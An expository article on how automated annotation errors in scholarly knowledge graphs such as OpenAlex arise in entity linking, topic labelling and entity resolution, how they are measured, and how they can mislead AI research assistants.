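# Errors in automatically annotated scholarly knowledge graphs and their effect on AI research assistants

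## What automated annotation is and how its errors are counted

A knowledge graph is a database of things, called nodes, and the named relations between them, called edges. In a scholarly knowledge graph, the nodes are papers, authors, institutions, topics, methods or findings, and an edge might record that a person wrote a paper. OpenAlex, maintained by a nonprofit of the same name, is a very large one. Its *Works Overview* reports about 329 million works, including articles, books, datasets and preprints.

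There are too many scholarly documents for people to describe by hand, so software describes most of them. Semantic annotation means attaching an identifier or label with a defined meaning to all or part of a text. In automated annotation, a program does this. AI research assistants (systems that search the literature, answer research questions or carry out research steps) can use these annotations to find and connect papers. A wrong annotation has the same form in the database as a right one, so a program cannot detect the error from the annotation alone.

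### One paper as a graph

In 2018 Heather Piwowar, Jason Priem and seven colleagues published *The state of OA*, a study of open-access publishing, in the journal PeerJ. An undated copy of the paper's OpenAlex record, Lively Kernel's *literature alex work example*, shows what a graph holds about a single article. Each statement in a knowledge graph is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. In plain words, the record contains triples such as these:

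- *The state of OA* – has author – Heather Piwowar
- *The state of OA* – appeared in – PeerJ
- *The state of OA* – has topic – scientometrics and bibliometrics research
- Bree Norlander (the sixth author) – has affiliation – University of Washington

Every name in the record has an identifier. The paper's OpenAlex identifier is W2741809807, and the record also gives its DOI (the standard identifier for publications) and its number in PubMed, the biomedical literature database. Authors have an ORCID iD, a personal identifier for researchers, and institutions have an identifier from the Research Organization Registry (ROR). Some subject tags link to entries in Wikidata, the general knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia. A program can use these identifiers to find what other databases hold about the same people and subjects.

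Linked data is graph data published with web identifiers, so that one dataset can point to things in another. OpenAlex does not release its data in that form, but Färber, Lamprecht and colleagues (2023) convert it in a separate project, *SemOpenAlex*. They turned the March 2023 release into 26.4 billion triples about 249 million works and 135 million authors, using RDF, the web's standard format for triples. They hold that OpenAlex is not a knowledge graph without this conversion. Others use the term more loosely, and *DBLPLink 2.0* (2025) lists OpenAlex first among its examples of well-known scholarly knowledge graphs.

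The conversion improves the format but cannot correct wrong labels. It can also preserve an old vocabulary. Färber and colleagues built SemOpenAlex around some 65,000 subject tags called concepts. OpenAlex has since frozen these tags and no longer adds them to new works, according to its *Concepts (deprecated)*. A description of SemOpenAlex's structure, archived in May 2025 in DBpedia Archivo's *SemOpenAlex Ontology* (2025), still includes them.

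*The state of OA* lists nine different affiliations, and its OpenAlex record gets some of them wrong. OpenAlex's software matched "Information School, University of Washington, Seattle, USA" to both the University of Washington and Seattle University, an unrelated institution, which gave three of the nine authors an affiliation they had not stated. It matched "Impactstory, Sanford, NC, USA" to a company named Impact Technology Development, apparently because the names look alike. It found no match for "FlourishOA, USA". OpenAlex replaced the matching software in September 2026 and may have corrected these links since.

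### Four different tasks

Those three cases belong to **entity linking**, the task of matching a phrase in a text (the mention) to the one graph entry it refers to. Scharpf, Breitinger and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Linking with Wikidata*, name three difficulties: one entity can have many names, one name can belong to many entities, and some entities have no entry in the graph. As an example of the first, OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that publications have used almost 200,000 distinct strings for the University of British Columbia, including typing errors. When the graph has no entry, the correct answer is NIL. The empty result for FlourishOA is therefore correct if the registry has no entry for that organisation, and a miss if it does.

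**Labelling a whole paper** doesn't require any particular phrase to occur in the text. A topic label is a subject category assigned to the whole paper. OpenAlex's classifier uses a work's title, abstract and journal or repository name to pick from a list of 4,516 topics, according to OpenAlex's *Topics*. MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, also labels whole papers, using a controlled vocabulary called the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). OpenAlex copies MeSH labels only for works that come from PubMed, according to OpenAlex's *Attributes*, so the field is blank for most of science. It is also blank for *The state of OA*, although PubMed lists that paper. A search that treats a missing MeSH label as a "no" will therefore make errors.

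**Relation extraction** means finding a statement in the text and storing it as a triple, for example that one method outperforms another on a certain dataset. A program can link both methods to the right entries and still get the triple wrong, by overlooking a "not" or reversing the comparison. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (Jiomekong, McGinty and colleagues, 2025) separates a paper's metadata (authors, journal, date) from its research contributions, which include relations of this sort. The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), a database of these contributions, relies heavily on human contributors, which helps explain why it covered only about 25,000 papers when Färber and colleagues compared it with their own graph.

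**Entity resolution** decides which existing entries denote the same thing and merges them. For example, a preprint, the journal version and a copy in a university repository should become one work. OpenAlex treats a shared identifier as proof of a match and otherwise compares titles and author names. Entity resolution can fail to merge entries for the same thing or wrongly merge entries for different things. The blog post *A major cleanup of journal records in OpenAlex* describes 85,611 papers filed under "Journal of the American Medical Association" as though that were a different journal from JAMA, which left about a sixth of JAMA's output missing from its page. Wrong merges were common among authors. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the organisation split about 3.2 million profiles that had combined different people.

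Entity resolution is also the most important task for DBLP, a bibliography of computer science with 7.2 million publications in June 2024. *The dblp Knowledge Graph and SPARQL Endpoint* (Ackermann, Bast and colleagues, 2024) describes how editors do much of this work by hand and keep placeholder authors for when they cannot tell who wrote a paper. OpenAlex depends on linking, labelling and resolution, and SemOpenAlex inherits the results of all three. A graph may have nearly every author right and a large share of its topics wrong, so a score for one task is no evidence of accuracy on the others.

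### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of assigned annotations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct annotations that the system assigned. In the record of *The state of OA*, the software made nine links from affiliations to institutions, and seven look correct, so precision is 7/9, or 78%. Recall depends on whether the graph has entries for Impactstory and FlourishOA. If it has both, the software found seven of nine correct links and recall is also 78%; if it has neither, there were only seven to find and recall is 100%.

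F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system with perfect precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of 18%.

The score also depends on what counts as one answer. The affiliation post reports over 98% precision and over 90% recall for OpenAlex's matching for most academic institutions. OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* says that the version in use until September 2026 named exactly the right institutions for 73% of a random sample of strings (its successor does so for 89%). These figures are compatible because the stricter measure counts a string as wrong if even one institution is missing or added, and a random sample includes companies and small institutes, which are harder to match than universities.

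When there are many labels, their scores can also be averaged in different ways. Suppose a system has an F1 of 90% on a label that applies to 10,000 papers and 30% on a label that applies to 50. The macro-average weights the two labels equally and is 60%. The micro-average pools all the individual decisions and stays near 90%, which hides the poor score on the rare label.

### Why rare subjects are hard to label

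The table shows results for a hypothetical labeller that identifies 90% of the papers relevant to a subject and correctly rejects 95% of the others. The first results are for a test sample in which half the papers are relevant, and the second are for a collection in which 2% are.

| | Test sample: 1,000 papers, 500 relevant | Collection: 10,000 papers, 200 relevant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant and labelled (true positives) | 450 | 180 |
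| Relevant but not labelled (false negatives) | 50 | 20 |
| Not relevant but labelled (false positives) | 25 | 490 |
| Not relevant and not labelled (true negatives) | 475 | 9,310 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 41.4% |

The labeller is the same in both columns, but the collection contains 9,800 irrelevant papers, and the 5% that it labels by mistake (490 papers) outnumber all the relevant ones. Of the 670 papers that receive the label, only 180, about 27%, are relevant. Using the number of labelled papers to measure the size of the subject would therefore overstate it more than threefold, unless the count were corrected for the two error rates.

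The general formula, with *p* for the share of relevant papers, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of irrelevant papers that wrongly get the label, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 27% to 29%. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the labeller would have to reject about 99.8% of the irrelevant papers instead of 95%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. The labeller's accuracy is 94.9%, but a program that never assigned the label would score 98%.

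### Gold standards and human disagreement

All these scores depend on a gold standard, a set of human-checked annotations that are treated as correct. Checking can usually settle some questions, such as whether two records describe the same article, but an article's subject is less definite. OpenAlex gives the example of a work on the statistics of cancer trials, which touches several subfields but must be assigned one primary subfield under OpenAlex's scheme. Two careful, competent readers could choose different ones.

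Such disagreement limits what a score can show. Suppose two experts each mark 20 papers in 1,000 as relevant and have 14 in common. They agree on 98.8% of the papers, but if the first expert's choices are the gold standard, the second expert's precision, recall and F1 are all 70%. A program that also scores 70% does about as well as a second expert. A program that scores 85% may have learned the first expert's habits, and it is hard to say whether that makes it better at identifying relevant papers.

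Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the matches that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each picked 2% of the papers at random would agree on about 96.1% of them, because both would reject almost all of the papers. Kappa for the two experts is (0.988 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or roughly 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotation projects often have experts discuss their disagreements and settle on one answer. This gives a cleaner standard, but the borderline papers are still ambiguous.

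The choice of standard can affect the measured error rate more than the quality of the system does. OpenAlex's previous topic classifier put works in the same broad field as two AI judges 44% of the time, and in the same field as the authors' own category 75% of the time. The first test used random works and the second used arXiv preprints, so the standard does not account for the whole gap. But OpenAlex had trained the classifier to predict which papers cite one another, while the AI judges used only titles and abstracts. The AI judges' verdicts are also not a gold standard in the strict sense.

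A gold standard can also contain errors. OpenAlex estimates that ORCID data is right about 95% of the time. Earlier versions of OpenAlex's author-matching software treated that data as a gold standard, which spread the remaining errors through its author records.

### From text to answer

An annotation error reaches a reader in stages: text, annotation, graph, retrieval and answer. For example, three authors listed the address of an information school at the University of Washington, and a matching program also linked that address to Seattle University. The graph then contained three triples connecting these authors to Seattle University.

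Suppose someone now asks a research assistant what Seattle University's researchers publish about. This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires following two or more relations in sequence, here from the university to its authors, from the authors to their papers and from the papers to their topics. An assistant with graph-based retrieval, often called GraphRAG, finds evidence for its language model by following such edges in the graph. It would arrive at *The state of OA*, which had 941 citations in the copied record. Even if every step after the bad link worked as designed, the assistant could answer that Seattle University has influential work in scientometrics.

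## How entity linking works and where it fails

An entity linker usually works in four steps. It marks a phrase in the text, looks up the graph entries the phrase might refer to, ranks these candidates, and then either links the phrase to the best one or returns NIL (no match). Errors in one step carry into later steps. For example, if the right entry is not among the candidates, no ranking method can select it.

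*A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems* (Bast, Hertel and Prange, 2023) scored six linkers on five sets of English text, mostly news and Wikipedia articles. The best linker, Amazon's ReFinED, had an average F1 of 73%. Its F1 for finding the right phrases was 83%, and it picked the right entry for 89% of the phrases it found. ReFinED therefore lost more of its score in finding phrases than in choosing entries, but many tests of linkers skip the first step by supplying the phrases in advance.

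### Finding the phrase

English names are easy to spot because they begin with capital letters, but most scientific terms do not. In the three older test sets that Bast and colleagues used, at most 1% of the mentions are in lower case. In the two new sets they made, the shares are 18% and 24%. Across all five sets, the linker ReFinED missed roughly three-quarters of the lower-case mentions. An older linker, TagMe, missed about half, but it also linked hundreds of lower-case phrases per test set that were not mentions.

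A linker can also get the boundaries of a phrase wrong. In "1936 Summer Olympics", the linker Ambiverse marked only "Summer Olympics", though it often still found the right entry in such cases. Shortening a scientific term is riskier, because the missing word may be the one that identifies the concept. For example, a linker might mark only "culture" in the sentence "We kept the HeLa cells in suspension culture for ten days" (HeLa is a widely used line of human cells). It would then miss the name of the technique, suspension culture, in which cells float in liquid instead of growing on a surface.

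### Looking up candidates

A large graph has millions of entries, so a linker first finds a short list of candidates by comparing spellings or numerical representations of meaning, and then ranks them. The right entry is often missing from the list. *LELA* (2026), which describes a linker that uses a large language model, reports that the lists contain the right entry for an average of 89% of mentions in a standard collection of tests. For things that share a name with something much better known, the figure is 57%, so even perfect ranking would get 43% of these mentions wrong.

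### Ranking the candidates

Most ranking methods draw on some mixture of prior popularity, context and coherence. The prior is the share of a phrase's uses that refer to a given entry, which developers often estimate by counting links in Wikipedia. Context measures how well the surrounding text fits the entry, and coherence measures how well the entry fits the other links in the same document. A simple version adds them up:

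score(*e*) = *a* × prior(*e*) + *b* × context(*e*) + *c* × coherence(*e*)

Here *e* is a candidate entry, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that a developer sets or a program learns from examples. Ambiverse and another linker, REL, use all of this evidence but combine it in more complicated ways.

In a second paper, *LELA*, Haffoudhi, Dobričić and colleagues (2026) suggest testing a linker on the word "culture", because it can mean growing cells in a laboratory or a people's arts and customs. The table shows how a linker might score the word in "We kept the HeLa cells in culture for ten days". The numbers are invented, and the weights are 0.3 for the prior, 0.4 for context and 0.3 for coherence.

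| Candidate | Prior | Context | Coherence | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Culture (arts and customs) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Cell culture | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.620 |
| Microbiological culture (growing microbes) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.335 |

Cell culture scores highest despite its low prior because it fits both the sentence and the link for HeLa. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, arts and customs would score highest, by 0.70 to 0.25. If the search had failed to return cell culture, microbiological culture would narrowly come first under the original weights, producing a wrong link that would look plausible in a biology paper.

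Linkers that rely heavily on the prior can do well in tests. Bast and colleagues included a baseline that ignores context and always picks the most popular candidate. It was right for 64% of the phrases it found, and its overall F1 was higher than TagMe's. It fails whenever a phrase refers to a less popular candidate, but such mentions make up only 7% to 15% of the test sets. A linker called Neural EL got 73% of these mentions wrong. ReFinED got 17.5% of them wrong, compared with 11% of all the phrases it found.

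Provatorova, Bhargav and colleagues (2021) call this problem entity overshadowing in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. They point out that the usual test sets come from convenient sources such as news articles and tweets, which favour common entries, and that scores on them are too optimistic. The figures in the first *LELA* paper support this. Always choosing the most frequent entry gives an average accuracy of 65% across its tests, but only 15% on overshadowed names.

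An entry can also be hard to link to because the graph contains little information about it, even if its subject is well known. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested Cultural Pangea, a model that can use both pictures and text, on linking phrases in five Asian languages to English Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 81% overall, but 38 percentage points lower on the 5% of entries with the fewest page views and 37 points lower on the 5% with the fewest statements in Wikidata. These two groups contained largely different entries; across the paper's 15 measures of rarity, two such groups shared only 37% of their entries on average. A new scientific method could easily have an entry with few statements even if everyone in its field knows the method.

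### When the graph has no suitable entry

A linker can return NIL when the best score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the linker in the example would still choose cell culture. If that candidate were missing, the linker would return NIL, so the graph would lack a link instead of containing a false one to microbiological culture.

A threshold is less useful for "suspension culture". If the graph has no entry for that technique, the right answer is NIL, but "cell culture" would still score well, and the linker would produce a link that is too broad. Scharpf and colleagues describe a similar risk with an article on *Homo sapiens*, which a linker could match to the general concept of humans instead of the biological species. Someone searching for papers on cell culture may find the broad link useful, but it hides the distinction from anyone comparing suspension culture with other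 techniques.

Language models can choose an entity from a list of candidates when the correct answer is NIL. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, built a linker for historical newspapers, music periodicals and scholarly commentaries on Greek classics. One program retrieves candidates from Wikidata, and a language model then chooses among them. When the model had to choose a candidate or reject them all in a single prompt, it was biased towards choosing one. Asking first whether any candidate matched, and then which one, helped it find more of the mentions that had no entry.

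Even with the separate question, the linker returned NIL for only 18% of the mentions in Swedish newspapers that had no entry in the gold standard, and linked the rest to an entry. In the classical commentaries, where only 2.4% of mentions have no entry, about nine in ten of its NIL results were wrong. The share of mentions without an entry ranged from 2.4% to 43% across the four collections, so a setting that works well on one collection may work badly on another.

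### Linking with language models

Many older linkers need training for the graph they link to. When DBLP, the computer science bibliography, added entries for journals and conferences, most of its linker would have needed retraining. *DBLPLink 2.0* instead uses general-purpose language models without further training.

Their example is a question about Ashish Vaswani's co-authors on "Attention is All You Need", a paper at the NeurIPS conference. A language model first picks out the person, the publication and the venue. A text search then fetches up to ten candidates for each name, and the program retrieves up to ten triples about each candidate, such as a statement that Vaswani wrote a certain paper. It gives the model each triple with the original question and asks whether this is the correct entity. Instead of waiting for a written answer, it reads the probability that the model's next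 word will be "yes". A candidate's score is the average logarithm of that probability over its *n* triples:

score(*e*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log P("yes" | question, triple *i*)

In the published example, the right Vaswani scores −13.4 and an author called Vaswani Lakshya scores −23.4. A score of −13.4 means a probability of less than two in a million, so the model is very unlikely to answer "yes" even for the right person. The scores are useful only for comparing candidates. The program links to the highest-scoring candidate however low its score, so it has no evident way to return NIL once the search has found a candidate.

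On 100 test questions, DBLPLink 2.0 had an F1 of 0.44 with a small model of 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.39 for taking the top result of the text search. None of the larger models the developers tested had a higher F1. The search was the main obstacle, since it returned a correct candidate for only 62% of the questions. Re-ranking put that candidate first for 49% of all questions, or about four-fifths of those for which the search had found one. The developers also used these 100 questions to choose the linker's settings, which may have raised its scores. The gain over plain text search is also small for a sample of this size.

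Letting the model search more than once may help. Pengpun and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model up to 20 rounds of searching in Wikipedia. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 84% without search to 88% with it. A version without such reasoning did slightly worse with the same search tool than with no search, and much worse with a simple keyword search. Even in the best system, 72% of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right entry.

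*Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (Hou, Zhang and Meng, 2025) describes DeepEL, a linker that uses GPT-4, now an old model, at every stage. The model writes a description of each mention to improve the candidate search, then picks an entry from a numbered list. Finally, DeepEL tests coherence by prompting the model to check whether the chosen entries fit together when all of them are filled into the sentence.

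DeepEL's average F1 over ten test sets was 82.5%, compared with 74.9% for ReFinED. Leaving out the final coherence check lowered DeepEL's average to 81.5%. The older linkers, REL and ReFinED, both had higher average scores than DeepEL on the four test sets closest to their training data. All these scores exclude mentions that have no entry in the graph, so they don't measure whether DeepEL can tell when to answer NIL.

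### When the gold standard is wrong

Santini and colleagues examined 100 links, 25 from each of their four collections, that counted as errors because they differed from the gold standard. They judged 18 of them correct. Most of these were mentions that annotators had marked as NIL, often because Wikidata had no entry at the time. Wikidata had since gained one, and the linker found it. In other cases Wikidata had two entries for the same thing, such as the playwright Sophocles, and the linker and the annotators picked different ones. Another 23 links were to something close or related, such as the *Odyssey* instead of Odysseus. The remaining 59 were simply wrong.

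This can noticeably change a score. If a linker has a measured accuracy of 65% and 18% of its apparent errors are correct, the corrected figure is about 71%. But this correction can only raise the score. Santini and colleagues did not sample the links counted as correct, some of which may be wrong because the linker and the annotators made the same mistake. A fair correction needs samples of both the apparent errors and the links counted as correct.

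Hou and colleagues sorted DeepEL's errors into four types: a wrong gold standard, a link that is too broad, a link that is too narrow, and no answer even though the right entry was on the list. They give no counts, but say the last three types were about equally common. They blame these on GPT-4's descriptions. For "Sony", the description focused on the company's musicians, and DeepEL chose Sony Music. It similarly linked "wind" to the entry for a gust of wind.

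Some of Hou and colleagues' complaints about gold standards look justified, such as one about a test set that links "Apple Inc." to Steve Jobs. Their complaint about the name "Stefani" is doubtful. The gold standard links it to Lady Gaga, but they prefer DeepEL's answer, Gwen Stefani. Lady Gaga's legal name is Stefani Germanotta, and the test set, KORE50, deliberately refers to people by partial names to make linking difficult, so the gold standard may well be right. People who review disputed links should ideally not know which answer came from the program, because a plausible wrong answer can persuade them.

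DBLPLink 2.0 was tested on questions from DBLP-QuAD, a dataset with faults. Shivashankar and Steinmetz (2023) examined it and three other datasets in *Challenges of Entity Linking in KGQA datasets*. One DBLP-QuAD question asks for the papers of "C. Li" and expects one particular author of that name, but gives no context to identify which, so a linker can only guess. Of the 2,738 entities in the test portion, 100 had identifiers that did not match the graph. Part of DBLPLink 2.0's 38% shortfall in candidates may therefore come from faults in the test data.

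Annotators can avoid some of these problems by recording which version of the graph they used, so that a later reader can tell an outdated NIL from a real one. They can also accept several answers where more than one is reasonable. Bast and colleagues did so for words like "American", which could refer to a country, its people or a language. Without the alternative answers, the linkers' average F1 was about 5% lower on one of the group's two new test sets and 4% lower on the other.

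### From news to science

Linkers that do well on news can do badly on scientific text. Haffoudhi and colleagues compared four linkers on seven kinds of text, and the table gives three of their results.

| Linker | F1 on news | F1 on science abstracts | Average over seven kinds of text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReFinED | 78.4% | 23.8% | 66.1% |
| Relik | 76.5% | 31.5% | 64.2% |
| LELA | 74.7% | 41.6% | 65.7% |
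| BLINK | 68.2% | 29.3% | 57.6% |

ReFinED was the best of the four on news and the worst on science abstracts. Its average is almost the same as LELA's, so someone who used the average to choose a linker for scientific papers could pick ReFinED, even though its F1 on science abstracts is little more than half of LELA's. This may be partly because ReFinED and Relik were trained on large amounts of annotated Wikipedia text, whereas LELA uses general-purpose language models without training for the task. But LELA's 42% is also low, and a scholarly graph with links from any of these programs would need a good deal of checking.

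Error rates can be far lower on easier material. *LMEnt* (2025), which annotates Wikipedia articles, reports three errors (2.7%) in a manual check of 112 mentions. Its software can use the articles' own hyperlinks as well as automatic linking. The sample contained only mentions that the software had found, so the figure does not measure how many it missed.

*What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) compares nine collections of annotated biomedical text on diseases, chemicals and cell types, and finds that collections similar in size or purpose differ substantially in other ways. Even a carefully annotated collection from the right field can be a poor test if it covers a narrow range of concepts, or if its test data overlaps with its training data, since a linker can then score well by memorizing answers.

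### False merges

When a linker matches two phrases to one entry, the graph treats them as names for the same thing. If the phrases name different things, the linker has wrongly merged them.

Boukhers, Zabulis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Construction of FAIR Digital Object Knowledge Graphs*, examined entity linking in 637 archaeological records from Europeana, which collects the catalogues of European museums, libraries and archives. A language model with 120 billion parameters selected the values that named something other records might share, and their program linked those values to entries in standard vocabularies. In 33 cases, the program combined differently written values that a plain text comparison would have kept apart. The researchers reviewed all 33 by hand and found 17 right and 16 wrong.

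The correct merges included "Athens" and its Greek spelling "Αθήνα", which together occurred in 135 records. The worst error combined 59 internal record codes under an entry for a virus, "Human parainfluenza virus 1". The program had misclassified the codes as names of historical periods. It combined another 47 codes under "ISO 2-numbers".

The error rate depends on whether one counts merges, alternative names or records. Almost half the merges were wrong, and these contained 142 of the 176 alternative names (81%). The wrong merges affected 163 records and the correct ones 327, so someone browsing the records would see more correct merges than wrong ones.

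The researchers also left the language field out of these figures because its results were so poor. The program linked the labels "en" and "English" to the artistic style English Baroque in 334 records. An automatic check accepted these links because it tested only whether the identifier came from a suitable vocabulary, not whether it was the right entry.

False merges can make a graph seem better connected than it is. One purpose of such a graph is to link records from different institutions, and 13 entries did so. One of them, the virus entry, connected 59 records across two countries.

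Linked data usually uses a relation called owl:sameAs to state that two identifiers denote the same thing. Boukhers and colleagues use it to connect their entries to outside vocabularies. Whatever is true of one identifier must then be true of the other, and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If a group of *m* identifiers correctly denotes one author and a group of *n* denotes another, a single wrong owl:sameAs link between the groups implies *m* × *n* false matches, or 100 if each group has ten. A program that follows these links will credit each author with the other's papers. If a link is missing between two groups that denote the same author, the program will find only some of that author's papers, but it will not add anyone else's.

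## Topic labels in general scholarly graphs

OpenAlex has twice changed how it labels papers by subject since it began in 2022, and other datasets still contain the older labels. A published error rate therefore applies only to one kind of label from one period.

### How OpenAlex assigns topics

OpenAlex's current subject labels, called topics, started as groups of papers that cite one another. *Classification of research publications based on data from OpenAlex* describes how researchers at Leiden University grouped 71 million articles, conference papers, preprints and book chapters from 2000 to 2023. An algorithm used 1.7 billion citation links to sort them into clusters of relatively closely linked papers. Papers that cite one another usually share a subject, but sometimes they share only a method or a dataset.

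A language model wrote a name and description for each cluster. One example in Leiden Madtrics' *An open approach for classifying research publications* is "Bibliometric Analysis", with ten keywords and a summary. The same method gave unsatisfactory names for the broader levels of the classification. OpenAlex instead placed each topic within the subject categories of Scopus, a commercial index, so every topic has a subfield, a field and a domain. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) argues that people adopted language models for this task before anyone had clearly defined what makes a descriptive label good. A name that is narrower than its cluster will look wrong on some papers even when the clustering is sound.

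A classifier then assigns up to three topics to each work. Until October 2026, OpenAlex used a classifier trained to predict a work's citation cluster from its title, abstract, citations and journal. The new classifier, which does not use citations, is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, that OpenAlex trained on two million works whose topics Claude Opus 5.5 had chosen. The list of topics did not change, so each topic identifier kept its name, but it now covers a different set of papers.

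The new classifier scored higher than the previous one in both of OpenAlex's tests. One test checked topic labels on random works against two AI judges, and the other checked labels on arXiv preprints against the categories their authors had chosen.

| Agreement with | Previous classifier | New classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI judges, exact topic | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| AI judges, broad field | 44.0% | 89.6% |
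| Authors' category, broad field | 75% | 83% |

For fields, the gain is 46 percentage points by the AI judges' standard but only eight by the authors'. OpenAlex acknowledges that the AI judges' test favours the new classifier, because it measures how well a topic fits the text. A language model also chose the training labels, so any mistake such models share would count as correct. But the new classifier improves most on datasets, works with no abstract and works in languages other than English, few of which are on arXiv. The true gain across the whole database could therefore be well above eight points.

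The rule that each work has only one primary subfield also causes problems. In *OpenAlex*, their review of the database, Borrego and Urbano (2025) describe an article on the regulation of animal cruelty in China whose classification did not mention law. They found this common in legal research, where the label often names the activity a law regulates. The example predates the new classifier, but the rule still applies. Searching all three topics instead of only the primary one recovers some of these papers.

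About 10% of works have no topic, and the gaps have not always been random. In February 2026, a user found topics missing from around 27% of documents, including more than 32 million articles (Augustyn, 2026, *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*). Another user replied that the gap began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when perhaps over 80% of works had no topic. OpenAlex later cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works. Until then, a chart of papers per topic would have shown almost every subject falling sharply at the end of 2025.

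### Concepts and keywords

OpenAlex's older subject tags, called concepts, came from the Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), a database Microsoft discontinued in 2021. OpenAlex trained a classifier on MAG's labels to reproduce MAG's tagging, according to OpenAlex's *End-to-End Process for Concept Tagging*. A high score against those labels means the classifier copied MAG well, including any errors MAG made consistently.

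OpenAlex's concepts form a tree with six levels. The software accepted every concept that scored above a cut-off and then added the broader concepts above it, so one wrong tag could lead to several more. OpenAlex replaced concepts with topics in 2024 because the concepts were hard to maintain and unevenly accurate, especially at the deeper levels. The concepts are no longer updated but remain on older works.

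OpenAlex also gives works keywords, which are more specific than topics. According to OpenAlex, its earlier method pooled the keywords of a work's topics, at most 30 in all, and kept up to five that best matched the title and abstract. If the topics were wrong, the right keywords were probably not in the pool. Jason (2026) gives examples in *OpenAlex keywords are finally good*. The paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves, from two merging black holes, had the keywords "Black hole (networking)" and "Binary number". A well-known review of deep learning had "Representation (politics)".

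Since October 2026, OpenAlex has used a small language model to write keywords directly from each work's title, abstract and venue. In a random sample of 400 works, GPT-6 Astra rated 91% of the new keywords and 44% of the old ones as accurate, according to OpenAlex's *Keywords*. For works with no abstract, the figure for new keywords is 78%. A keyword enters the vocabulary only when it describes at least 100 works, so a very new or small subject may have no keyword.

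### Seventy papers in four graphs

In *Are Scientific Annotations Consistently Represented across Science Knowledge Graphs?*, Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo (2025) compared the labels that four graphs gave to the same papers. They began with about 200 AI papers from 2023 to 2025 and kept the 70 that all four graphs had labelled. OpenAlex and OpenAIRE (a European collection of research records) assign labels automatically. Papers with Code, which linked machine-learning papers to software and test results, combined automatic matching with human editing. ORKG's labels come mainly from people.

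The first author read each title and abstract and accepted a label only if it was relevant, accurate in context and specific enough. She rejected borderline cases. She accepted 1,046 of 2,756 labels, or 38%.

| Graph | Labels | Accepted labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers with Code | 1,171 | 317 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| OpenAlex | 867 | 339 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
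| OpenAIRE | 520 | 257 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| ORKG | 198 | 133 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Some topic labels are obviously wrong. OpenAlex gave law and political science labels to "Pride and Prejudice", a paper about language models that favour their own output, apparently because its title contains the word "prejudice". It also labelled a paper on completing knowledge graphs "paleontology" and "mechanical engineering", and labelled the papers presenting the language models OLMo and MiniCPM "meteorology". In Papers with Code, the labels for Microsoft's Phi-3 language model included a long phrase about ways to contact Delta Airlines, which was probably spam.

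Human contributors also chose poor labels. The only ORKG label for MiniCPM was "generic". About a third of ORKG's labels failed the review, which suggests that the standard was strict and that this explains some of the automatic systems' low scores.

No paper had a label that all four graphs shared. Across the 70 papers, OpenAlex and OpenAIRE had 71 accepted labels in common, while ORKG and OpenAIRE had one. This low overlap is weak evidence of error, because the graphs describe different things. For Google's Gemini 1.5 language model, OpenAIRE gave broad fields such as "information sciences" and ORKG gave the research problem "finding pre-trained large language model", which could both be right. The comparison also required identical strings, so it did not match "language modeling" with "language modelling", two spellings that Papers with Code had used on one paper.

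Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, the same month Ciuciu-Kiss and Garijo downloaded its data. The 27% precision therefore applies to data from around the time the site closed.

### What the four scores measure

The near-perfect recall is largely a result of how the study measured it. The reviewer removed labels but did not add any that all the graphs had missed, and the study scored each graph against the accepted labels from its own output. A graph that gave each paper one correct label and missed ten others could still have a recall of 100%.

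A fairer test might pool the accepted labels from all four graphs, which would give about 940 labels after subtracting the overlaps. OpenAlex supplied about 36% of them and ORKG about 14%. These figures probably underestimate recall, because a graph would be penalized for using a different name for the same subject. Even so, the ranking depends heavily on the standard used, since ORKG has the highest F1 in the study but would have the lowest recall against the pooled labels.

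OpenAIRE's recall of 72% looks odd under the study's method, because a graph should not miss labels that came from its own output. The reviewer probably rewrote some broad or inconsistently spelled labels. Exact matching counts each rewritten label as two errors, a false positive for the original and a false negative for the new version. OpenAIRE has 257 accepted labels out of 520, or 49%, but its reported precision is 35%. If the rewritten labels counted as correct, OpenAIRE would rank above OpenAlex in precision.

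Counting overly general labels as wrong also lowers the scores. "Computer science" accurately describes a paper on language models, but it is of little use for finding papers on a narrow subject. The study does not count false labels and overly broad ones separately, so some of the 61% of OpenAlex labels that failed may be true but too broad.

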